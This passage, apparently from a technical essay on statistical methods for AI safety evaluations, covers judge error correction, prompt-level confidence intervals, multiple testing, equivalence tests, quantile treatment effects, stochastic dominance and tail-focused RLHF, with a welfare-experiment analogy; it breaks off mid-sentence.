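In a before-and-after comparison, differences caused by the test can look like effects of the intervention. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* describes a study of six models working inside *scaffolds*, software that organizes a model's work into steps. One scaffold, which splits a task among several copies of the model, seemed to reduce safety by 7.3 percentage points. However, the copies were receiving multiple-choice questions without the answer choices, and restoring the choices recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss.

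Question format alone can change scores a great deal. On BBQ, a test of social bias, five models gave safe answers 83% of the time when the questions were multiple-choice and 99.2% when the same questions were open-ended. The study also nearly reported a 48-point gap caused by a bug in the code for extracting answers. The scores looked normal, and only reading the raw responses next to them revealed the bug. An evaluator looking for unusual changes in small categories can expect to find bugs like this fairly often.

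### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless responses it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for the effect of both on a measured rate:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity}\times\text{true rate} + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{true rate})$$

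If a judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, a doubling of the true failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the observed rate only from 1.09% to 1.18%. At the 0.1% failure rate, 11 of every 12 flagged responses are false alarms. Detecting the doubling with this judge would take about 222,000 responses per model, over nine times as many as with a perfect judge.

Real automated judges can be much worse. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared automated judges with human annotators on 1,435 responses to harmless prompts. The annotators labeled 45 responses harmful, while the judges flagged 352. The judges had a false-positive rate of 23.4% and missed 42.2% of the harmful responses, so only about 26 of their 352 flags were correct.

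For rare failures, the best remedy is to have people read every response the judge flags. In the example above, this removes the false alarms and leaves only the harmful responses the judge caught, at rates of 0.09% and 0.18%. Detecting the difference between those rates takes about 26,000 responses per model. The judge would flag roughly 600 responses across the two models, which one person could read in a few days, and the comparison would need almost 400,000 fewer model responses.

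Reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote a response or what the judge decided. The labeling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) showed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges pulls people toward agreeing with it. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used a better procedure, in which an annotator labeled 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The sample deliberately included extra unsafe outcomes.

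Reviewing flagged responses doesn't find the harmful ones that the judge passes. If an intervention makes harmful answers subtler, the judge will miss more of them and the intervention will look like a success. A random sample of passed responses would catch few of these, because only about one in 10,000 is harmful in this example. Two more practical options are to lower the judge's threshold so that it flags more borderline cases, and to test the judge on known harmful answers written in each model's style.

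For more common failures, the evaluator can estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample with human labels and then solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval for this estimate that includes the uncertainty from the labeled sample. Its formula implies that when failures are rare, nearly all of that added uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's specificity, so most of the labels should go to harmless responses.

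Even then, correcting the measured rate for misclassification is unreliable when failures are rare. With 1,000 labeled harmless responses, an estimated specificity of 99% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, which is three times a true failure rate of 0.1%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* shows an extreme case, in which a correction for film recommendations relied on three labels of one type, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

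### When the judge treats the two models differently

If the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models, false alarms cancel in the comparison, and the observed change is the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Estimating those rates from one model's labeled responses and using them for both relies on this assumption. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the test data changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is actually right or wrong.

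That condition can fail badly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case in which judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw scores from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma, correcting both models with a shared labeled sample increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

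Labeling a separate sample for each model worked better. The method that did best, PPI++, starts from a model's human-labeled rate and adjusts it according to how the judge's scores on the full test differ from its scores on the labeled sample. It gives the judge's scores less weight when the judge is poor. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead, 14.9 points, was too large.

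Those judges were nearly useless on Gemma's biology answers, so errors this large may be unusual. But safety judges have the same weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that they are less accurate on models other than those used to validate them, and that on adversarial tests they averaged only slightly better than chance. Safety training often changes how a model writes, for example by adding warnings or long explanations to its refusals. In the scaffolding study, keyword-based scoring would have misclassified such refusals as partial compliance, creating or reversing five findings. An evaluator should therefore label responses from both versions of a model and check that the judge's error rates match before assuming that the errors cancel.

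### Confidence intervals for prompts, not responses

If an evaluator samples 20 responses to each of 500 prompts, the 10,000 responses are not independent. Suppose 25 of the prompts always fail and the rest never do. The failure rate is 5%, and treating the responses as independent gives a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. For a claim about requests of this kind, the correct standard error is 0.97 points, because the evaluator has observed only 500 requests.

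To bootstrap a confidence interval for the change in the score, the evaluator should resample whole prompts rather than individual responses. Each round draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, with repeats allowed, and keeps every response to them from both models. The evaluator computes the change in the score, repeats the process a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If many prompts are variations on a template, the evaluator should resample templates instead.

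NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, separates two things that a score can measure. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the exact questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider population of similar questions. In the example above, running the same 500 prompts again would give exactly 5% every time, so the benchmark figure has no uncertainty, but the estimate for similar requests still has a standard error of 0.97 points. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Safety claims are nearly always about requests that aren't in the test, so they need the wider interval for generalized accuracy.

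Neither interval covers variation between training runs. An evaluator who compares one model from before an intervention with one from after can make claims about those two models, but needs several training runs to show that the training method works.

A quantile comparison produces a curve of differences, from the median through the 99th percentile and beyond. If each point on the curve has its own 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval misses the true difference is well above 5%. A *simultaneous band* is wide enough to contain the whole true curve 95% of the time. To build one, the evaluator recomputes the curve in each bootstrap round, divides its absolute deviation from the original curve at each point by that point's standard error, and records the largest result. The 95th percentile of these largest results then replaces 1.96 as the multiplier for the standard errors.

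Simpler bands of constant width are too wide to be useful in the tails. With 1,000 prompts, the standard one allows an error of 4.3 percentage points in the share of outcomes below any score, which is more than four times the size of a 1% tail. On a five-point severity scale, quantiles jump in whole steps, so a band over the four exceedance rates works better. Statisticians have used simultaneous bands for decades, but using them to compare safety scores is still a proposal.

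### Testing many categories at once

If an evaluator tests 20 categories at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming independent tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 20, so a category counts as changed only if its p-value is below 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm under 5%, but the evaluator needs nearly twice as many prompts for the same power.

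The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It ranks the 20 p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with 5% × k/20, and flags every result up to the last one at or below its threshold. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied the method to its main tests and reported exploratory tests separately, without correction. This division is sensible if researchers decide which tests are which before seeing the results.

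In safety work, the lenient method is a sensible first screen because missing a serious regression is usually worse than investigating a false alarm. The evaluator can then retest the flagged categories on new prompts, applying a strict correction to that smaller number of tests.

*Partial pooling* deals with the same problem by adjusting the estimates. It pulls each category's result toward the average of all categories, and it pulls harder when the category has few prompts:

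$$\text{pooled change} = w\times\text{category's change} + (1-w)\times\text{average change}, \qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

Here s is the standard error of the category's change and τ is how much true changes typically vary between categories. Suppose τ is 2 percentage points, failure rates are around 5% and the average change is zero. A 10-point rise in a category with 20 prompts shrinks to 0.8 points, while the same rise in a category with 770 prompts shrinks only to 7.6 points.

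*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) used this kind of model on 29,923 results from 54 AI models, where many combinations of model and task had little data. NIST recommends a related family, generalized linear mixed models, which gave narrower intervals for 22 AI models on three capability tests but required more assumptions. One of these assumptions is that an unusually large change is probably exaggerated, so pooling shrinks it. That is dangerous in safety work, where a large change in one small category is exactly what the evaluator is looking for. With τ at 2 points, the 20-point rise in self-harm failures in Example A would shrink to less than 4 points. Evaluators should therefore always report the raw figures next to the pooled ones.

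### One prompt that looks like a trend

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, studied guard models, classifiers that screen requests for harm. After they fine-tuned one, WildGuard, on 2,000 harmless examples, the overall attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. With a protective training method they developed, the rate was 3.6%. They also published rates for 22 categories.

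Every category rate is a multiple of either 6.25% or 10%, up to rounding, which suggests that some categories have 16 prompts and the others have 10. The totals confirm this. The ten categories with 10 prompts each add up to 7, 13 and 4 successful attacks out of 100, matching the published rates for JailbreakBench, one of the four test sets. The totals for the other 12 categories match the published rates for two more test sets. The table converts some of the percentages back into counts. Its last row includes 100 prompts from AdvBench, the fourth test set, which aren't in any of the categories.

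| Category | Prompts | Original | Fine-tuned | With protective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware and hacking | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Hate, harassment and discrimination | 16 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Illegal goods and services | 16 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Chemical and biological | 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Physical harm | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All prompts | 392 | 36 | 67 | 14 |

The overall result holds up. Fine-tuning raised the success rate by 7.9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.4. The individual categories have too few prompts to support much on their own. Hossain and colleagues describe a 30-point increase for malware and hacking, but that is a difference of three prompts. In the hate category, the difference is three successes against none among 16 prompts, which gives a p-value of 0.23. They report that fine-tuning raised the rate in 14 of the 22 categories, but their table shows 11, and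 in five of those the difference is a single prompt.

Physical harm is the clearest case of reading too much into a small difference. The success rate there was zero for the original and fine-tuned models and 10% with the protective method. Hossain and colleagues call this an isolated regression and attribute it to a shortage of physical-harm examples in the data behind their method. They may be right about the shortage, but the regression is one prompt out of ten. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.3% to 45% for one in ten and zero to 31% for none in ten, so the difference may be due to chance.

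### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no change"

Small categories can also lead a developer to miss a real increase in failures. If a model fails one of 100 self-harm prompts before an intervention and four of 100 after it, the difference isn't statistically significant. But the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.3 percentage points to a rise of 7.3. A developer who reports "no significant change" has not ruled out a rise that would probably block a release.

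An *equivalence test* requires evidence that nothing changed. The evaluator sets a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter, and declares two models equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between them falls inside it. A small sample produces a wide interval and fails the test, whereas in an ordinary significance test it makes a finding of "no difference" more likely. Safety evaluators often care only about deterioration, so they can use a one-sided version, the non-inferiority test. Showing that a 2% failure rate has not risen by more than one percentage point takes about 2,400 prompts per model, for 80% power at the 5% level.

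An equivalence test on the average has the same limits as the average. The two runs in Example A would pass with a margin of one point either way. The scaffolding study set a margin of two points in advance and found one scaffold equivalent to using the models directly, but it warned that this overall result was misleading. Its figures on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) show how that can happen. The scaffold that splits up tasks improved the average score by about two points, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

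Comparing tails requires a separate equivalence margin and usually more data. Zhou tested whether pairs of models were equivalent in their mean toxicity score and in the average of their worst tenth of scores, with a margin twice as large for the tail. All three pairs among the three smaller models had equivalent means, but only one pair also passed the tail test, even with 30,000 prompts per model. The other two pairs had similar tail averages, but their confidence intervals were too wide to rule out a difference larger than the margin.

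## Comparing the two outcome distributions

Once an evaluator has outcomes for the same test with and without an intervention, the usual next step is to average each list and subtract. It takes little more work to sort both lists from least to most harmful and subtract them position by position. With 1,000 outcomes in each list, the evaluator compares the two 500th outcomes, the two 950th outcomes, and so on up to the two worst. The differences form a curve, which economists call the *quantile treatment effect* (QTE):

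$$\mathrm{QTE}(\tau)=Q_1(\tau)-Q_0(\tau)$$

Here τ is a share between 0 and 1, Q₁(τ) is the quantile at that share with the intervention, and Q₀(τ) is the quantile without it. If QTE(0.95) is −0.10, the 95th percentile is 0.10 lower with the intervention. A positive value means more harm at that quantile with the intervention.

The evaluator can also turn the comparison around, by fixing a severity threshold t and measuring how the share of outcomes above it has changed. If Y₁ is an outcome with the intervention and Y₀ an outcome without it, the difference in *exceedance rates* is

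$$\Delta E(t)=P(Y_1>t)-P(Y_0>t)$$

On a graph of the two cumulative distributions, a quantile effect is the horizontal distance between the curves, and a difference in exceedance rates is the vertical distance. The complete set of either kind of distance describes the whole change, so the choice between them is practical. Exceedance rates suit severity ratings, while quantiles suit failure probabilities, which have no obvious cutoff.

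The mean effect is the area under the quantile curve, counting the parts below zero as negative:

$$\text{mean effect}=\int_0^1 \mathrm{QTE}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

The average of the position-by-position differences equals the difference between the two averages, because sorting a list doesn't change its average. So if the mean effect is zero, the positive and negative differences along the curve cancel, but the curve may still be far from flat.

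### Where the method comes from

According to *Rectified Linear Unit Regression* (Oka, 2026), the statisticians Kjell Doksum and Erich Lehmann introduced quantile treatment effects in 1974 and 1975. In 1978 Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett published quantile regression, which relates the quantiles of an outcome to other variables, much as ordinary regression does for the mean. In 2007 Sergio Firpo showed how to estimate quantile effects when treated and untreated people differ in ways recorded in the data.

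Economists have since used these methods on many policies. In *Program Evaluation and Causal Inference with High-Dimensional Data* (2013), Belloni, Chernozhukov and colleagues estimated that taking part in a 401(k), an American retirement savings plan, raises financial assets far more at high quantiles than at low ones. The calculations have also become quick. In *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026), Yan, Zhu and colleagues trained a single model that estimates mean and quantile effects in about 0.02 seconds per dataset.

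Economists need most of these methods because they can't usually observe the same people with and without a policy, and the people who sign up for a program tend to differ from those who don't. Safety evaluators can give both versions of a model exactly the same prompts, so they can estimate the curve by sorting each version's scores and subtracting one set from the other. However, using the curve to judge a safety intervention is still a proposal.

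### The Jobs First experiment

Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2006), in *What Mean Impacts Miss*, used quantile effects to reanalyze a randomized experiment with Jobs First, Connecticut's alternative to Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC). AFDC was the main American cash-welfare program until 1996. On paper, it eventually reduced a woman's benefit by a dollar for every dollar she earned above a small allowance. Under Jobs First, she kept the full benefit as long as she earned less than the federal poverty line, and lost all of it if she earned more. Unlike AFDC, Jobs First also had a time limit of 21 months, though many women got exemptions or extensions.

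These rules give different women opposite incentives. A woman with no job has a new reason to take one, while a woman who would earn slightly more than the poverty line has a reason to cut her hours and keep the benefit. Some women would not work under either program. Economic theory therefore predicts that, before the time limit takes effect, Jobs First will leave the bottom of the earnings distribution unchanged, raise the middle, and reduce part of the top. Because the theory predicts this pattern in advance, finding it in the data is more convincing than finding an unpredicted difference at one quantile.

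Between January 1996 and February 1997, the research organization MDRC randomly assigned 2,396 cases to Jobs First and 2,407 to AFDC. It then collected four years of state records on earnings, cash welfare and food stamps. Bitler and colleagues treated each woman's record for each quarter as one observation, and analyzed the first seven quarters separately because nobody could reach the time limit in that period.

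In those seven quarters, Jobs First raised average earnings by $82 a quarter, which was not statistically significant. The quantile effects were zero almost everywhere below the median, because women in both groups had no earnings in about half of all quarters. The effects were positive from the 49th to the 82nd percentile, reaching $500, and negative from the 88th to the 97th, reaching −$300. This matches the predicted pattern, but the evidence for the fall near the top is fairly weak. Only the fall at the 92nd percentile was significant in a two-sided test, and a test of the largest fall gave a p-value of 0.07 or 0.11, depending on which quantiles it included.

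The mean was even less informative about total income in the last nine quarters, when time limits had begun to stop some women's payments. Average income was $2,748 a quarter in the Jobs First group and $2,733 in the AFDC group. After adjustment for small initial differences between the groups, the mean effect was $14, with a standard error of $78. The table compares the groups at every tenth percentile.

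| Percentile of quarterly income | AFDC | Jobs First | Quantile effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 20th | $200 | $150 | −$50 |
| 30th | $1,300 | $1,000 | −$300 |
| 40th | $1,900 | $1,800 | −$100 |
| 50th | $2,350 | $2,400 | +$50 |
| 60th | $2,850 | $3,050 | +$200 |
| 70th | $3,500 | $3,800 | +$300 |
| 80th | $4,500 | $4,650 | +$150 |
| 90th | $5,900 | $5,900 | $0 |

These nine effects average $28, close to the mean effect of $14, and averaging over every quantile would give $14. Jobs First lowered incomes by up to $300 a quarter in the lower half of the distribution, almost a quarter of a woman's income there, and raised them by as much in the upper half. An analyst who saw only the mean would conclude that the program had no effect on income.

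The evidence for the gains is stronger than the evidence for the losses. Bitler and colleagues estimated 97 income effects, of which 25 were significantly positive and 10 were significantly negative, based on 90% intervals. A joint test of whether income fell anywhere between the 19th and 38th percentiles gave a p-value of 0.075, and a test of the largest fall gave 0.022.

Comparing mean effects by group did not reveal how much the effects of welfare reform varied. Researchers had commonly compared the mean effect on women who had dropped out of high school with the mean effect on women who had finished. In this experiment the two mean effects were almost the same, but the quantile effects varied as much within each group as they did overall. Safety evaluators who break a score down only by topic may likewise miss variation within each topic.

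The −$300 effect at the 30th percentile shows that Jobs First made some women worse off. It doesn't show that any particular woman lost $300, because the women at that percentile under Jobs First may not be the ones who would have been there under AFDC. As *Causal Inference on Distribution Functions* (2021) points out, a quantile effect is generally not a quantile of the individual effects. Similarly, if any quantile of harm rises, some prompts must have become worse, but identifying them requires comparing each prompt's harm with and without the intervention.

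Some decisions don't depend on which prompts got which outcomes. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) argues that a policymaker who must give everyone the same treatment should base the choice only on the two outcome distributions. A developer choosing between the old and new versions of a model is often in that position. But the argument holds only if the outcome measure captures everything the developer cares about. In Example A, the two pooled distributions were identical, but most people would care that failures had moved from misuse and privacy requests to self-harm requests.

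### Example B

Example B is another invented test, with 1,000 prompts, but its outcome is each prompt's failure probability instead of a yes-or-no label.

Before the intervention, 900 prompts never produce a harmful response, 90 produce one 10% of the time, and 10 produce one 20% of the time. Afterward, 980 never produce one, 10 produce one 20% of the time, and 10 produce one 90% of the time. The average failure probability is 0.011 in both cases. The next table lines up the two sorted lists, and its last column multiplies each quantile effect by the share of positions it covers.

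| Position in the sorted list | Before | After | Quantile effect | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the 90th percentile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90th to 98th | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.008 |
| 98th to 99th | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 | +0.001 |
| Above the 99th | 0.20 | 0.90 | +0.70 | +0.007 |
| Whole list | 0.011 | 0.011 | | 0 |

The effect is −0.10 at the 95th percentile, +0.10 at the 98.5th and +0.70 at the 99.5th. The improvement covers eight times as many percentiles as the large deterioration at the top, but is only a seventh as big at each one. It exactly offsets the combined effect of that deterioration and the small rise between the 98th and 99th percentiles.

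Exceedance rates show the same change. The share of prompts with a failure probability above 0.05 falls from 10% to 2%, the share above 0.15 rises from 1% to 2%, and the share above 0.50 rises from zero to 1%. An evaluator using only the lowest threshold would correctly report that the intervention had eliminated four fifths of the risky prompts, while one using only the highest would correctly report that it had created a kind of failure the model never had before.

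Real models have the wide spread of failure probabilities that the example assumes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which another model reworded 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. Rewording alone could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator who sampled only a few responses, or always took the model's most likely one, would have missed many of these shifts. A prompt with a failure probability of zero may therefore have a close paraphrase that fails quite often, so the 980 zeros in Example B do not show that the model is safe on other wordings of the same requests.

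### Averaging over the tail

A single quantile can be a fragile summary. In Example B, the 99th percentile is 0.20 after the intervention. If one of the prompts that fail 20% of the time failed 90% of the time instead, the 99th percentile would rise to 0.90. The quantile depends only on the outcome at one rank, not on how bad the outcomes beyond it are.

The *tail average* avoids this by averaging all outcomes in the worst stated share. Finance researchers call it *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR). For the worst share s it is

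$$T(s)=\frac{1}{s}\int_{1-s}^{1}Q(\tau)\,d\tau$$

The change in the tail average is the average of the quantile effects over the same range. In the worst 5% of Example B, three fifths of the positions improve by 0.10, a fifth worsen by 0.10 and a fifth worsen by 0.70. The average effect is +0.10, which matches the rise in the tail average from 0.12 to 0.22. If the one extra prompt became worse, this tail average would rise only from 0.22 to about 0.23.

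Oka defines the *average quantile treatment effect* over any range of quantiles and shows that it equals the mean effect when the range covers all of them. The definition also works for outcomes with many ties, such as severity ratings. One of Oka's examples is an Oregon lottery that offered public health insurance to low-income adults. The outcome is the number of outpatient visits each of 23,441 people had made in six months. The average effect of the offer was close to zero in each of the lowest three tenths of the distribution and positive in each of the other seven, where it tended to be larger at higher quantiles. The estimate for the top tenth was the least precise, because few people make very many visits.

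Safety evaluators can expect the same difficulty, since the tail they care about most contains the fewest outcomes. The ordinary bootstrap also gives unreliable confidence intervals if the outcomes jump exactly where the tail begins, as they do at the 99th percentile in Example B. Oka uses a modified version in that case.

### Why the summaries disagree

Whether Example B's intervention made the model safer depends on which summary is used. The values in the last two rows of this table are calculated on the assumption that repeated responses to a prompt are independent.

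| Summary | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure probability | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Chance that a random prompt fails at least once in ten draws | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Chance that a random prompt fails three times out of three | 0.02% | 0.74% |

The average of the worst 10% misses the change because that tenth contains every prompt that ever fails, both before and after the intervention. Its average is therefore just the overall mean multiplied by ten. Any larger tail also gives a multiple of the mean. A very small tail has a different problem, since the average of the worst 1% here uses only ten prompts.

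The figure for ten draws moves in the opposite direction from the smaller tail averages. A prompt with a failure probability p fails at least once in ten draws with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

The chance of at least one failure in ten attempts rises steeply with p at first and then levels off. It is 65% at p = 0.10 and 89% at p = 0.20, so going from 0.20 to 0.90 adds only 11 percentage points, while going from 0.10 to zero removes all 65. In the sorted lists, 80 positions fall from 0.10 to zero and ten rise from 0.20 to 0.90, so the intervention looks very successful by this measure. The chance of three failures in a row is p³, which stays tiny until p is large. By that measure, the ten prompts at 0.90 determine almost the whole result.

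The right summary therefore depends on who is sending the requests:

- If ordinary users send each prompt once, the mean gives the expected number of harmful responses. It is 11 per thousand requests in both cases, so the intervention has made no difference to the total.
- If a persistent user wants one particular thing and keeps pressing the button for a new answer, the chance of at least one failure in ten draws is the relevant figure, and it has fallen by almost three quarters.
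- If attackers can choose among requests, or learn from each other which ones work, they will go straight to the ten prompts that now fail 90% of the time. The average of the worst 1% shows how exposed the model is to them.
- If a misuse requires the model to comply every time, as an automated scam might, the chance of repeated failure matters most, and it has risen about 43-fold.

An evaluator can choose among these figures without noticing. Suppose the test draws ten responses to each prompt. The share of prompts with any harmful response is the ten-draw figure, so it falls from 6.8% to 1.9%. The share of all responses that are harmful, computed from the same responses, does not change.

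The ten prompts that now fail 90% of the time are at least easier to find and fix than the 100 that used to fail occasionally. But if the model goes into use before anyone fixes them, attackers will find them just as easily.

### Stochastic dominance

*Stochastic dominance* tests whether every reasonable summary agrees on which distribution is better. Textbook definitions usually assume that larger outcomes are better, so the inequalities reverse when the outcome is harm.

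One distribution has *first-order dominance* over another if it is at least as good at every quantile. For an intervention that means

$$Q_1(\tau)\le Q_0(\tau)\quad\text{for every }\tau$$

or, equivalently, that the exceedance rate does not rise at any threshold. Anyone who prefers less harm to more should then prefer the new distribution, however they weigh mild harm against severe harm. Example B fails the test in both directions. The intervention lowers the 95th percentile but raises the 98.5th, so neither distribution dominates.

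*Second-order dominance* is easier to satisfy. It requires the tail average to be no higher for every share:

$$T_1(s)\le T_0(s)\quad\text{for every }s$$

At s = 1, the tail average equals the mean, so an intervention that raises the mean can't meet this standard. In Example B, the original model dominates the new one because its tail average is lower for every share below 10% and the same for every larger share.

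Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* that if one option second-order dominates another, every risk-averse decision maker prefers it. Here, a risk-averse evaluator thinks an extra percentage point of failure probability is at least as bad on a prompt that already fails often as on one that rarely fails. All such evaluators should keep the old model or be indifferent. Someone worried about persistent users may reasonably disagree, because with those users the first few percentage points of failure probability cause most of the harm.

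The Jobs First results for the last nine quarters don't satisfy either kind of dominance. More income is better, so the tail to worry about is the bottom one, and Jobs First did worse there, which means it doesn't dominate AFDC. AFDC doesn't dominate either, because its mean was slightly lower. Which program comes out ahead therefore depends on how much weight the poorest women get. In the 2003 working-paper version of *What Mean Impacts Miss*, Bitler and colleagues found that the comparison did depend on how averse to inequality one is, as well as on how they valued earnings relative to welfare payments and whether they counted the greater cost of Jobs First.

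Strict dominance is hard to establish with real data, because a single crossing at any quantile breaks it and noise often produces one. Nitsure and colleagues therefore also use *almost dominance*, which allows small violations. They square the gap between the distributions at each quantile and calculate what share of the total comes from quantiles where the supposedly better distribution is worse.

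In Example B, 14% of the squared gap counts against the original model and 86% against the new one. The original model would therefore pass a first-order test that tolerated violations of up to 25%, one of the limits that Nitsure and colleagues tried, but would fail at their strictest limit of 8%. Squaring gives one gap of 0.70 as much weight as 49 gaps of 0.10, so this method strongly favors avoiding large deteriorations. The unsquared gaps in Example B split evenly between the two models, so evaluators who use squared gaps should disclose that the method favors avoiding large deteriorations.

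### Rankings that change with the summary

Nitsure and colleagues applied these ideas to 12 language models that each answered 5,000 instructions. They combined eight automatic measures of how well an answer matched the expected one into a single score. Leaderboards at the time often ranked models by *mean win rate*, which is how often a model beats the others. Google's Flan-T5 came sixth by that measure. It came close to last when the researchers compared quantiles or tail averages, because its poor answers were much worse than other models'.

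This is evidence against counting wins, but only indirect evidence against averaging scores. A win rate counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one, whereas a disastrous loss would lower a mean score more. The experiment measured how well models followed instructions, so the worst-scoring answers were useless but not necessarily harmful.

Their second experiment did concern harm. Five models completed about 20,000 prompts, ten times each, and an automatic classifier scored the results for toxicity. On the combined set of prompts, comparing quantiles and comparing tail averages gave the same ranking, with MosaicML's MPT 30B least toxic and Llama 2 70B most toxic. The ranking did change with the text being scored. Falcon 40B came fourth when the classifier scored only the completions and second when it scored each prompt and completion together. For these models, the choice of text to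 score affected the ranking more than the choice between the two kinds of dominance.

### Training against the whole distribution

If the average is a poor guide to the worst behavior, it may also be a poor training target. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to raise the average score its responses get from a *reward model*, which predicts human preferences. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative that Chaudhary and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their method maximizes the average score of the worst-scoring share of responses, a tail average where low rewards are the bad outcomes.

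*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole distribution. It starts from Safe RLHF, which rewards helpfulness while limiting the average *cost*, a learned score for harmfulness. Its replacement, RAD, compares the new model's costs with those of the starting model at each quantile and requires the improvements to add up to a set amount.

The developer can weight the quantiles according to which risks matter. Equal weights make the difference between two models' weighted costs a difference in means, and putting all the weight on the highest quantiles makes it a difference in tail averages. Most of the summaries in this family are weighted averages of the quantile effects:

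$$\text{change in weighted cost}=\int_0^1 w(\tau)\,\mathrm{QTE}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

However, the training requirement has a gap because it adds up the improvements without subtracting the deteriorations. With equal weights, it would include the 0.008 of improvement in Example B but leave out the 0.008 of deterioration. Putting all the weight on the worst 1% would fix this case, because nothing improves there. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of lower risk holds only if the deteriorations vanish, but say that these typically approach zero by the end of training.

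Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, using seven weightings and three training runs for each. The cost model classified 55% of the starting model's responses as safe, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF. With RAD, the figure was 97% for the tail-average weighting and between 94% and 96% for four others. They write that RAD consistently produces more safe responses than Safe RLHF, but two weightings produced fewer in this test. Equal weighting gave 92%. Weighting concentrated around a single quantile gave 88%, with a standard deviation of ten points between runs, so a single quantile seems to be an unreliable training target as well as a fragile summary.

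In a real experiment, the RAD model with the tail-average weighting had lower costs than Safe RLHF in the upper quantiles but a higher average cost. The difference in average cost was modest, about 9% of the reduction that Safe RLHF had achieved. A developer would therefore choose Safe RLHF when judging by average cost, but RAD when judging by the tail. This comparison is the closest that any of this work comes to reporting a quantile treatment effect for a safety intervention. However, the published table adds up the quantile differences for each pair of models into one number, whereas the full curve would show where the costs crossed.

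These costs come from the same model that guided the training, so RAD may partly have learned to score well on that model. Chittepu and colleagues also ran a more independent test on HarmBench, with GPT-4o-mini judging which of two responses was less harmful. The RAD model with the tail-average weighting beat Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts, lost on 24.9% and tied on the rest. The win and loss rates had standard deviations of 6.6 to 7.8 points across runs, so that lead could easily be chance. RAD led by 8 to 10 points with two other weightings that emphasize the tail. But win rates only count how often a response was judged less harmful, so they can't show whether the worst responses became less severe.

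## Comparing each prompt with itself

Suppose a test has 100 prompts. Half produce a harmful response 10% of the time, and the other half do so 60% of the time. An intervention swaps the two halves' failure probabilities, so 50 prompts get worse by 50 percentage points and the other 50 improve by the same amount. The sorted list of failure probabilities stays the same, so every quantile effect and every change in a tail average is zero, even though every prompt's failure probability has changed.

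Sorting the outcomes throws away the information about which prompt each one came from. Evaluators can keep that information by comparing each prompt's two outcomes directly.

### Rank invariance

A quantile effect matches the effect on individual prompts only under *rank invariance*, the assumption that an intervention leaves the order of the prompts unchanged. Under this assumption, the prompt at the 95th percentile of harm before the intervention stays there afterward, so an effect of +0.10 at that percentile means that the prompt became worse by 0.10. In the example above, the order reverses, so the quantile effects do not match the actual change for any prompt.

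Economists usually have to assume rank invariance or settle for bounds, because they see each person under only one policy. An experiment like Jobs First gives two separate distributions, and many ways of matching up the individuals fit them equally well. For a yes-or-no outcome the bounds are simple. If the failure rate is p₀ without the intervention and p₁ with it, the share of cases that go from acceptable to harmful satisfies

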